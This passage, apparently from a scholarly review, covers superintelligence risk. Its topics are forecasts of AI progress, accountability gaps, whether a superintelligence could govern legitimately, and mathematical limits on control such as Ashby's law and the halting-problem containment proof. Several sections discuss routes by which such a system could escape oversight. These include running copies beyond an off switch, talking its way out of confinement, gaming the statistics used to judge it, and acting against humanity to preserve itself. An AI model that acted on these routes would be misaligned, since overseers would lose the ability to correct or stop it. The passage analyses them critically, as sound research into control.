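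Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI progress to slow. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. New hardware needs mines, factories and energy, and transistors are already so small that physics makes them difficult to shrink further.

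Thorstad also doubts that intelligence keeps pace with computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the games' rating scale is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds.

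Bostrom supported his assumption about falling difficulty with Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years. He supposed that computers had improved at roughly this rate under roughly constant effort. But Thorstad points out that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research. The history of Moore's law therefore suggests that improvement gets harder, not easier as Bostrom assumed.

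*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a system with diminishing returns, in which each improvement is half the size of the last, so it never more than doubles its original intelligence. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies that some shrinking gains add up without limit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually passes any number, but it takes 12,367 terms to pass ten. At one improvement a day, a system with gains in this pattern would need almost 34 years to become ten times as intelligent, so growth without limit may still be far too slow for an intelligence explosion.

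Thorstad's case relies partly on forecasts that Moore's law would end in the 2020s, if it had not ended already. Slower chip improvement has not brought a general slowdown in AI so far, because developers have bought many more chips and improved their methods. Measured progress had even sped up by late 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010. Moore's law alone would give about 1.4 times a year. Still, progress that depends on ever larger purchases fits Thorstad's claim that each step costs more, and spending cannot grow this fast forever.

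Research from 2026 leaves open whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that self-improvement could in principle lead to hyperbolic growth, but that real conditions usually slow such growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that a system that gets better at improving itself over a few generations may not keep accelerating. A large gain in one generation may not make the next generation arrive sooner, and checking each new version may take more resources. The paper recommends measuring the gains, time and resources of successive generations together, and testing whether advances in AI research carry over to other fields.

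Thorstad argues persuasively that nobody should treat runaway growth as the default. But an S-shaped curve can level off far above human ability, and the amplification claim does not depend on an intelligence explosion. His own example of a bottleneck allows a tenfold speedup, which is enough for MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century. The objection weakens arguments that superintelligence would cause human extinction more than it weakens the amplification claim. Thorstad points out that without an explosion, defenders of the extinction arguments have to explain how one system would gain power over all its rivals when those rivals had time to respond. They must also show that a less powerful machine could destroy humanity, and that people should act now instead of leaving the problem to a later generation that knows more.

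### Intelligence, power and the pace of adoption

Wiener's war machine was dangerous because an army had put it in charge of weapons, which intelligence alone would not have given it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) attack both the premise of high stakes and the premise of slower correction. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate, superintelligent species. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still call normal technologies. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it.

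Their prediction depends on a distinction between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that adoption in safety-critical work lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. Passing a medical exam doesn't prove that a model can run a ward, and a hospital would need new procedures, training and insurance before using it that way. If adoption is this slow, people have time to find and correct mistakes before AI does much important work.

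They also deny that a more capable system automatically becomes a more powerful one. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains that they see safety as chiefly a matter of institutions, incentives and regulation, which determine how much power a system gets. Davis had made a similar point about Bostrom's book. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence might compare to people as people do to mice, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant compared to a mouse. He noted that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared without giving any animal power comparable to that of humans.

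On this view, people can control a machine without being as clever as it is. A company's directors may know less about finance than their treasurer, but they can still require a second signature on large payments. Davis would keep power grids and nuclear weapons under conventional programs that people understand well. He would also give any machine that might try to preserve itself a built-in off switch that it could not reach.

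Some of these controls look less secure against a superintelligence. An off switch inside one computer does not stop copies running elsewhere, and Bostrom had already pointed out in 2003 that artificial minds would be easy to copy. He also thought, like Vinge, that a confined superintelligence might talk its way out. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* argues that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than he made. Bostrom did not say that a superintelligence would be omnipotent, and it would not have to be to get around one particular switch.

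Davis also argued that running faster only saves time, because a machine ten times slower can do anything the faster one can if people wait ten times as long. This is true of a mathematical proof. But in the compressed Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum, so advice that takes over three hours would come too late.

The forecast of slow adoption has been only partly accurate. In 2014 Davis was willing to halt AI research far short of human intelligence, and expected that such limits would not affect any real research in the foreseeable future. By 2026 they would affect every leading AI company. Programmers, including those who build AI, have adopted it within a few years rather than decades. An AI company using its own models for research faces few of the barriers that slow adoption in a hospital, and this use could speed up everything else. *Existential and/or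 Normal Technology* adds that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China will push organisations to adopt AI faster. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects at first would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to defend their view, publishing a companion guide to their essay in September 2025, according to the version of *AI as Normal Technology* on their own site. But a normal technology can still be very powerful. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan foresees AI systems that chief executives could defer to on most or all of their big decisions. If executives did this, these capable systems would gain power because people had chosen to give it to them. Even a company that kept the right to overrule its AI might lose the ability to tell when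 it should.

This objection succeeds against the idea that a very intelligent machine is automatically powerful. It is less reassuring about cases where people have strong reasons to give machines more power. The safeguards it relies on also work only while somebody maintains them.

### Firms, markets and states

The premise that correction will be slower may be too pessimistic, because people already live with organisations that outpace any individual. Nobody understands everything that a large bank does, let alone the world economy, but people still deposit their wages and buy bread. They rely on courts, auditors, journalists, competitors and elections to catch some of the bad decisions, rather than checking each one themselves. They might build similar institutions around machines.

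Bostrom wrote in 2003 that corporations and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They can do things no individual could, but they are not integrated enough to count as single intellects, and they do much worse than one person at many tasks. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Organisations also consist of people, so an auditor who wants to know why a bank made a loan can ask the employee who approved it and usually understand the answer. The gap in ability between the auditor and the employee is limited, but the gap between people and a superintelligence might be so large that no explanation would help.

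The comparison can also support the amplification claim. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote Leggett's argument that people have already created a "corporate market machine" which is better at manipulating and controlling individuals than any human is, and whose single overarching goal is a return on capital. Leggett sees existing institutions as an example of the problem. Institutions that do keep firms in check often learned how from disasters. For example, the United States introduced federal deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. People could not learn in this way from a failure that left nobody to introduce reforms.

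Ordinary institutions show that a society can control things no single member understands. This is a good reply to the claim that a lending program is uncontrollable merely because no one person can follow all its decisions. The reply weakens as machines replace the employees auditors could question, the journalists who might expose a fault, and the competitors who might offer something better.

### Unstated assumptions and a limited supply of worry

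Other critics think that writers on existential risk take too much for granted. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024 for peer-reviewed papers on the subject. They found 233 records and analysed the 81 that remained after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. Many of the 81 presented humans and machines as rivals and treated success at games or on benchmarks as a sign of general ability. A considerable share described uncontrollable AI in terms of consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without explaining how a machine would acquire these qualities.

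Bareis and colleagues also found many attempts to calculate when a catastrophe would happen or how likely it was, including an argument that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures give speculation a false appearance of precision. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI depends on. This criticism applies mainly to the premise of greater capability, because ignoring these conditions can make continued growth look inevitable.

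An assumption can be unstated and still be true, so the review does not show that the argument is wrong. The review also covers only part of the debate. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases leave out some publications and apparently some points of view, and that critics seem to publish elsewhere. They searched before the publication of MIRI's 2025 statement and of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, which discusses computing power and industrial expansion at length. The complaint about consciousness does not affect the basic argument, because a machine can cause harm without being conscious, as Wiener's bottle factory does when it bankrupts its owner.

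Bareis and colleagues also think that, because politicians and the public can follow only so many problems, dramatic talk of extinction draws effort away from present harms, such as the concentration of power in large technology companies. In *On artificial superintelligence and the problem of charismatic extinction threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) explain why this might happen. They accept that superintelligence is possible but call it a "charismatic" threat, borrowing the sociologist Max Weber's term for the appeal of certain leaders. Their main example is Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. They also draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a finite pool of worry. Someone who worries too much about Skynet may have too little worry left for climate change, which makes a less exciting story. In a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity'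 w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad similarly argues for concentrating on present problems such as poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism.

This objection is about how people respond to the argument, so all five premises could be true even if the objection is right. To show that worrying about superintelligence does harm, critics would need evidence of whether it reduces concern or spending elsewhere, and by how much. A review of academic papers cannot provide that evidence. The time people spend worrying about superintelligence might also have otherwise gone to something trivial. The conflict is sharpest when money can go to only one cause, as when a donor chooses between malaria nets and research on aligning superintelligence. It is milder for work on oversight, since a regulator who hires staff able to investigate a fast lending program also helps the applicants whom the program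 wrongly refuses today.

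## Responsibility, accountability and legitimacy when people cannot follow the decisions

Even if developers solved alignment, so that every machine did what the people in charge of it wanted, the machines would still make some mistakes, and somebody would have to answer for them. The machines would also make decisions that bind people who never agreed to obey them, and it is unclear what would give machines that right. Both problems could get worse if machines outpaced human decision-making, because the usual ways of assigning blame and justifying power depend on somebody being able to follow what the decision-maker is doing.

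### Errors that nobody could have prevented

People normally hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person had some control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explains that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it will do, and anyone who then uses it takes over responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

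Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns from the traffic in an office building and adjusts its own program to shorten the average wait. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its program since the sale. The elevator may not even be defective, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias calls this a responsibility gap, because nobody had enough control over the machine to deserve the blame.

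The elevator was doing what its owners wanted, so better alignment would not close the responsibility gap, and human supervision might not either. Matthias says people sometimes cannot supervise a machine because it has information they lack, or because it handles too many variables too quickly, as a system directing 16 elevators in a 90-floor building does. If he is right, the gap should widen as machines do more work that people cannot follow.

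The law can close much of this gap. Societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and legislatures can make a company pay for harm it could not have prevented. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) thinks existing legal frameworks can handle the gaps that AI creates in the short term. He recommends traceable code, strict duties of oversight and a requirement that companies can pay for potential harm. He opposes making AI systems legal persons for now, because the maker of a self-driving car could then argue that the car itself should pay the damages, even if it owned nothing.

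An injured person can receive compensation even when nobody deserves blame. Compensation does less for someone who wants an explanation from whoever made the decision. It may also do little to prevent further accidents if the company that pays does not know how to avoid them.

### Blaming the nearest person

When responsibility is unclear, the public sometimes blames whoever was nearest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology instead.

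One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had a little over four minutes to recover. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Its angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back.

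American news coverage focused more on the pilots than on the sensors, which Airbus had begun to replace on this model but not yet on this aircraft. Under the certification rules, too, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed.

Elish accepts that the pilots should have been able to save the plane. She also points out that automation has made flying much safer overall. Fewer people die, but the remaining pilots may take the blame for failures they only partly controlled, which a count of deaths would not show.

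Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could learn of the fault only from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish studied a few famous accidents, which show that misplaced blame occurs but not how common it is.

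The supervisor of a superintelligence might have much less control than a pilot. An official who had to approve 4,000 of its decisions in an eight-hour day would have about seven seconds for each. Her signature would formally close the responsibility gap, but only by making her responsible for decisions she had no chance to judge.

### Six tests for a machine in government

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligence could properly hold public authority. Rost's example is deliberately favourable to the machine, which at least tries to do its job. A constitution limits it to a particular task, such as verifying compliance with a treaty, and human governments keep all other powers. They can suspend, replace or dissolve the machine's role, and they must renew it periodically.

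Rost applies six tests drawn from political theory and AI safety research. A proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate.

| Test | Question in plain words | Rost's finding for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Does it have the right to make binding decisions for others? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face consequences? | Fails for now, though technical progress might help |
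| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Unsolved, though technical progress might help |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest and restrain its power? | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it handle only what lower levels of government cannot? | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it fails? | Structural failure that better design might fix |

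Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability itself and would persist however engineers built the machine. Four of the six tests fail in this way.

Existing institutions manage smaller gaps in understanding than the one between people and a superintelligence. Most citizens and legislators could not set interest rates, but central banks still answer to them. Legislators can see whether inflation is near its target. They can question the bank's leaders and judge their answers with help from staff economists, and they can eventually replace those leaders.

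The Roman dictator shows how people can correct a ruler who is strong enough to resist. In an emergency, the Senate could appoint a dictator with full authority for up to six months to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus, the classic example, took office in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. According to Rost, the arrangement worked because the dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans, society expected him to step down, and he faced consequences if he did not. Where such conditions have weakened, emergency powers have tended to grow and outlast the emergency.

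A superintelligence would have to accept limits it could escape. If it did so because it was aligned, its overseers would be relying on its goodwill. Engineers might make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for a system that capable. A less capable machine might be unable to escape, but it would not be a superintelligence. Rost leaves open whether a machine might decide for itself that keeping people's trust was the best way to govern.

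In all of Rost's examples of working institutions, those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Theories of government assume this but seldom mention it, because it has always been true. Rost calls a gap in mental ability "bounded" if overseers can still judge the ruler's performance independently, and "radical" if they can no longer do so well enough for checks on the ruler to work.

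This definition settles part of the argument in advance, because a gap counts as radical only if it undermines the checks. It remains uncertain whether a superintelligence would create such a gap in every task that people might give it. Rost answers a related objection, that a ruler nobody can understand was certain to fail tests taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the tests, and that the tests separate problems engineers or constitution-writers might solve from problems that need new theory. This is a good defence of the tests, but it does not show how wide the gap would be.

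### Opacity and incomprehensibility

The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if its use rests on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens cannot accept or reject reasons that they cannot assess. They might be unable to assess a machine's reasons because the reasons are hidden from them (opacity) or because they could not understand them (incomprehensibility). Rost thinks only incomprehensibility is a structural problem.

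Opacity means that people lack the tools or the access to see how a machine reaches its decisions. Rost's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use it in sentencing, provided they received warnings about its limits. Defendants could not examine how it produced its estimates because the developer treated the method as a trade secret. Since COMPAS is a simple statistical model, publishing the formula would have solved that problem. Modern AI systems are harder to make transparent because researchers still have only partial methods for tracing how they work, but better methods might eventually solve this.

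Incomprehensibility means that people could not follow the reasoning even if they could see all of it. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion because judge and reader think in similar ways. Rost argues that a superintelligence would govern better than people because it could think in ways that they cannot. It would lose that advantage if it had to use only reasoning that people could follow.

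The problem might extend to moral reasoning, though this is conjecture because no superintelligence exists yet. Fly (2025), in *The Ethical Event Horizon*, proposes that human ethical norms are simplifications that people need because they can hold only a little in mind at once. For example, it is easier to follow the rule "keep your promises" than to estimate every consequence of breaking a particular promise. A superintelligence might not need such simplifications, so it could reach moral conclusions that baffle people, who would have trouble telling whether those conclusions were deeper insights or mistakes.

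Rost may also overstate how much a machine would lose by having to explain itself. Finding an answer is often much harder than checking it. A student who could never have discovered a proof can sometimes verify every step, and a citizen can assess a judge's argument without knowing how the judge first thought of it. A superintelligence might therefore think in ways that nobody could follow but still give reasons that people could check. This seems more likely when a decision rests on a few considerations than when it depends on weighing thousands of small effects against each other. Rost accepts that if the difficulty is opacity, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical problem that researchers might solve.

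### Whether knowing best is enough

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that even real expertise does not give anyone the right to rule. This would apply to a superintelligence even if it governed so well that people saw no need to follow its reasoning. Estlund calls the opposite assumption the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to the would-be ruler: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

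Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for another source of authority. He argues that the justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. The views of people who are, for example, crazy or vicious do not qualify. Even if the pope has direct knowledge of God's will, it does not follow that the state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because a reasonable atheist does not believe that the pope has this knowledge.

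Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters. A jury's verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but only because trials tend to get the right answer, which a coin toss would not. He defends democracy as better than chance and as the most reliable procedure that people with different views can reasonably accept. He grants that a more accurate procedure might exist, so evidence that a superintelligence made better laws than parliament would not refute him.

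The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of experts would. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), and said that there can sometimes be a satisfactory answer to what makes someone boss, but that "because I know best" is not one. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that knowing best still seems a better reason than being more numerous. His reply is somewhat persuasive when everyone can see who knows best. If every reasonable person recognised a superintelligence as the best judge of how to prevent epidemics, Estlund's argument would give less reason to resist its authority on that subject.

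People would find it harder to agree on who judges moral questions best than on who has the most technical skill. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, points out that someone who cannot make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. Patients with no medical training can compare doctors by how many people they cure. But people have to use their own moral views to judge whether someone has a good record on moral questions. Citizens who disagree about abortion or taxation will tend to pick different experts, and a government needs most citizens to accept the same one. A superintelligence could have an excellent record in medicine without persuading people that it knew how to balance liberty against security.

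Viehoff's argument is compatible with voters choosing a ruler for its expertise, because the ruler's authority would then come from the office. If a large majority voted to give a superintelligence a limited role, it would have a much better claim to legitimacy than one that seized power. That claim would weaken over time if voters could not tell how well the machine had done when deciding whether to renew its role.

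The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed what may be the easiest route to legitimacy, the service conception of authority, which he later revised in *The Problem of Authority*. On this view, a ruler has authority when people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by using their own judgement. They do not need to understand how the ruler thinks. A passenger who wants to save someone having a heart attack on a plane should do what the doctor on board says, even if he could not explain the instructions.

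*The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses the complaint that Raz's theory would give legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. Rost raises a different difficulty, that people still have to judge the ruler's record. They can do this for a central bank, but a superintelligence might change the economy so much that nobody could say what would have happened without it, and it could anticipate and influence the statistics people used to judge it. Raz's theory therefore supports a machine's authority most when its results are easy to see, and least when it has wide powers over society.

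### A benevolent ruler

A tenant whose landlord could evict her at any moment for any reason depends on his staying kind, even if he never evicts her. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say she is not free, because he defines freedom as the absence of anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not they use it. Rost applies this definition to superintelligence and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent machine would dominate people if they could not effectively contest what it did.

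When human institutions dominate people, reformers can restrict the institutions' powers or replace their officials. These remedies may not help when the domination comes from a machine's far greater ability. A legal right to overrule the machine would be useless if nobody could tell when to use it, as with the off switch in Wiener's bottle factory. Pettit's theory also assumes that people can recognise when a ruler is acting arbitrarily. Rost doubts that anyone has worked out what contesting a decision would mean when one side is so much more capable than the other.

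Not everyone shares Pettit's idea of freedom. Someone who thinks freedom is the absence of interference would not object that a kind landlord or a benevolent machine makes people less free, and would worry only about whether the kindness would last. But people living under a superintelligence might be unable to tell whether it would stay benevolent, so even on this view they would have a practical reason to want some control over it.

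### Checks that fail together

Human institutions rely on several checks because one can work when another fails. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. Rost argues that a radical gap would remove much of this protection. People cannot accept a ruler's reasons without understanding them, hold it accountable without evaluating its work, or contest arbitrary decisions without recognising them. All three depend on people's ability to judge the ruler independently, so legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would weaken together.

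If three independent checks each miss one abuse in ten, only one abuse in a thousand gets past all of them. If the checks always miss the same abuses, one in ten gets through. An institution could therefore formally keep all three checks and still become a hundred times more likely to let an abuse through.

One of the two structural failures that better design might fix is that a successful superintelligence would tend to collect more powers. Legislatures might hand over new subjects one at a time because it had handled earlier ones well. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate and receive approval afterwards. Since problems such as trade and public health overlap, it could also find good reasons to extend its work from one to another. Each step might be lawful and sensible, but lower governments could end up with little left to decide. Rost suggests that independent reviewers could enforce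 clear boundaries.

The other problem with relying on a single machine is that if it broke down or began to go wrong, everything that depended on it would suffer at once. Human governments have this problem too, and they reduce it by dividing power among bodies that can carry on without each other.

### Judging by results

Many people would probably accept a ruler they could not understand if it ended poverty and prevented wars. Rost calls this the strongest case for government by AI. It is strong partly because refusing such a ruler would mean giving up these benefits. If a superintelligence could save a million lives a year, people who rejected it as illegitimate would have to explain why those lives mattered less than the right to make their own mistakes.

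Rost replies that judging by results still requires a standard and a way to tell when the ruler falls short of it. A government might measure education by test scores, then find that scores rise while children learn less. People have often caught such problems because they understood both the measure and what it was meant to measure. A superintelligence might understand how the two relate far better than its overseers, who would then have to ask it whether their measures were any good.

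Rost's reply is weaker for results that people can see for themselves, such as the absence of famine or an end to children dying of malaria. It is stronger for gradual losses, such as people becoming less able to organise politically, and for choices whose effects take a century to appear. Results could therefore justify giving a machine a narrow job with visible outcomes, which is close to Rost's suggestion for future proposals, but success at that job would not justify giving it general power.

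A government could also use the machine only as an adviser, as the Wisconsin court required for COMPAS. A judge can disagree with COMPAS because she can assess the offender herself. Officials who could not assess a superintelligence's advice would have to follow or ignore it blindly. If they nearly always followed it, its advice would in practice determine the government's decisions, but the officials would still take the blame for them.

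### Several machines, or coexistence

Rost considers only one governing machine, but accepts that several with different objectives might check each other. Having several would improve resilience, since the others could continue if one failed. It might also reduce the risk of domination, because a machine that abused its power would face rivals as capable as itself. People would still have to know whether the machines were restraining each other or cooperating against humans.

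*Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (Inoue, 2026) uses Aristotle's classification of governments by how many rule and for whose benefit. A single superintelligence could resemble a good king or a tyrant, depending on whether alignment succeeded. Inoue expects several competing systems to resemble an oligarchy, with each serving its own interests, and considers lasting cooperation for the common good highly unlikely. Inoue finds a network in which many AI systems, people and companies depend on each other most promising, though this could also break down into something like mob rule.

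Machines that depended on a network would have a reason to keep it stable. But this would protect people only while the machines needed them, and superintelligent systems might come to need only one another. Having more machines would therefore reduce the danger from any one machine but would not ensure that people had a say.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig doubts that people should try to control a superintelligence. He regards the problem as mainly political rather than technological, because people and machines would need to find a way to live together peacefully while each could harm the other. In *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, Totschnig (2023) argues that writers on AI risk have neglected the possibility that a machine might see humanity as a threat to its existence and try to eliminate it. If so, efforts to control the machine could provoke the catastrophe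 they were meant to prevent.

This is a serious objection to controls that would threaten a machine with interests of its own. It is weaker against the controls in Rost's example, where the machine is trying to do its assigned job and may have no wish to survive beyond it. Totschnig's proposal also depends on mutual vulnerability. A machine far more capable than people might be vulnerable to them only briefly, and afterwards it would have much less reason to bargain. Even while it was vulnerable, people would need to check whether it was keeping its side of an agreement, which they could not do if its actions were too fast or complicated to follow.

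## Mathematical limits on overseeing a more capable system

Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of control are impossible, but the proofs depend on conditions that a real machine might not meet. Several writers have used these proofs to argue that nobody could control a superintelligence.

### The law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on control in animals and machines. Variety here means the number of different possibilities. Under the law, if each disturbance calls for a different response, a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances.

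One of Ashby's examples is a press photographer with twenty subjects that differ in brightness and distance. If he wants all his negatives to come out alike, his camera needs at least twenty settings. With only five settings, at most five negatives can match, one from each setting, because two subjects photographed at the same setting come out differently. The twenty negatives will therefore come out in at least four different ways.

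Ashby also wrote the law as an inequality. Write V_D for the variety of the disturbances, V_R for the variety of the controller's responses and V_O for the variety of the outcomes, all measured in bits (one bit is a choice between two possibilities):

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

For the photographer, V_D is about 4.3 bits and V_R about 2.3, so V_O is at least 2 bits, or four outcomes.

A controller must also respond in time. Chin and colleagues, who apply Ashby's law to AI, count how often a controller can intervene as part of its variety. A supervisor who chooses one of eight responses every minute supplies three bits a minute. If a machine can go wrong in any of eight ways every second, and each needs a different response, it produces 180 bits a minute. The supervisor can cancel at most a sixtieth of that, however well she chooses.

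Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth may cause designers to miss options. Ashby had also held that the law does not depend on experiment, since it only describes which combinations of disturbances, responses and outcomes are possible. It holds whenever its conditions are met, but the photographer's situation leaves unusually little room for error.

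If each camera setting gave the same result for two of the subjects, five settings could make ten negatives match, and all twenty negatives could have as few as two different results. Ashby's fuller version of the inequality allows for this. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online cybernetics encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, calls such tolerance "buffering". Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, but copes with a complex environment because these changes are normally enough to carry it somewhere better.

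An off switch is an extreme case in which one response can deal with a million different faults, because switching off a factory has much the same result whatever was about to go wrong. This works only if stopping is safe, which it would not be for an aircraft's engines in flight, and if the machine does not prevent people from stopping it.

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, the physicists Touchette and Lloyd proved a related limit on what a controller can do without knowledge. They measured control by how far it reduces uncertainty about a system's state. Each additional bit of information that a controller gathers about the system lets it reduce this uncertainty by at most one more bit than it could have without looking. Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip the switch or leave it alone. The controller cannot make the lamp more likely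 to be off without looking, but once it has looked, it can ensure that the lamp is off. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory similarly had a working switch but no information about when to use it.

People can often get around Ashby's law by finding patterns. A machine may seem able to fail in a million ways, but if nearly all the failures come from ten causes, a supervisor may need only ten remedies. Ashby considered finding such patterns the only hope for a controller with fixed capacity who cannot accept a lower standard.

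People can also build tools that multiply their control. Ashby imagined a water bath whose temperature needs correcting, up or down, 100 times a day, which comes to 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of choices, the owner gets about 36 times as much control over that year as he supplies. Twenty people could not keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity by adjusting the controls themselves, but they might manage it by maintaining two thousand air conditioners. A filter that shows a bank's reviewers only the unusual loans works on the same principle.

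Ashby hoped that people would build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. His law does not rule this out, because a tool can have more capacity than its maker. But the maker still has to know whether the tool works. A mechanic can test an air conditioner with a thermometer. If people used one AI system to monitor another and could not judge the monitor's reports, they would need some other way to check whether it worked.

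### Deciding whether a program will do harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use computer science to make a stronger claim of impossibility in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They argue that people could never be certain of containing a superintelligence, because no procedure can always tell whether a program will harm people. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always correctly determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input.

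The proof assumes that a perfect harm checker exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Choose any program, T, and any input for it. Nobody knows whether T will ever stop.
2. Write a new program that runs T in isolation, where it can do no damage, and then does something harmful if T stops.
3. Give the new program to the harm checker. The new program does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
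4. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether T stops. Since this would work for every T, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Little in this argument is specific to harm. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem showing that, for any behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly determine whether every program has it. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that this applies to superintelligence too, so people might not even be able to tell that a superintelligent system had arrived.

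The argument does not depend on a difference in intelligence either. A superintelligent checker would fail too, even if it only had to check programs written by people. The theorem therefore gives little direct support to the amplification claim, which is about what happens as machines get further ahead of people.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied within weeks in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER mainly argues that the theorem rules out a method that works for every program, while engineers need to understand only the program they are working on. Similarly, people have proved Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), though pessimistic about containing powerful AI, also notes that the proof applies "only for arbitrary programs".

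Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply. Engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, for restricted kinds of software such as train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence could not be restricted in this way, because solving problems like epidemics and climate change would require it to take in the state of the world and be able to run any program. CSER answers that designers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out the steps of any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

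CSER has the stronger argument about the theorem, because a machine that can run any program will not necessarily run one whose effects nobody can predict. But CSER accepts that complex programs may be very hard to predict in practice, and Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks might make the chance of error very small. The practical disagreement is therefore about how large the remaining risk would be, which the theorem does not determine.

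### Checking a restricted class

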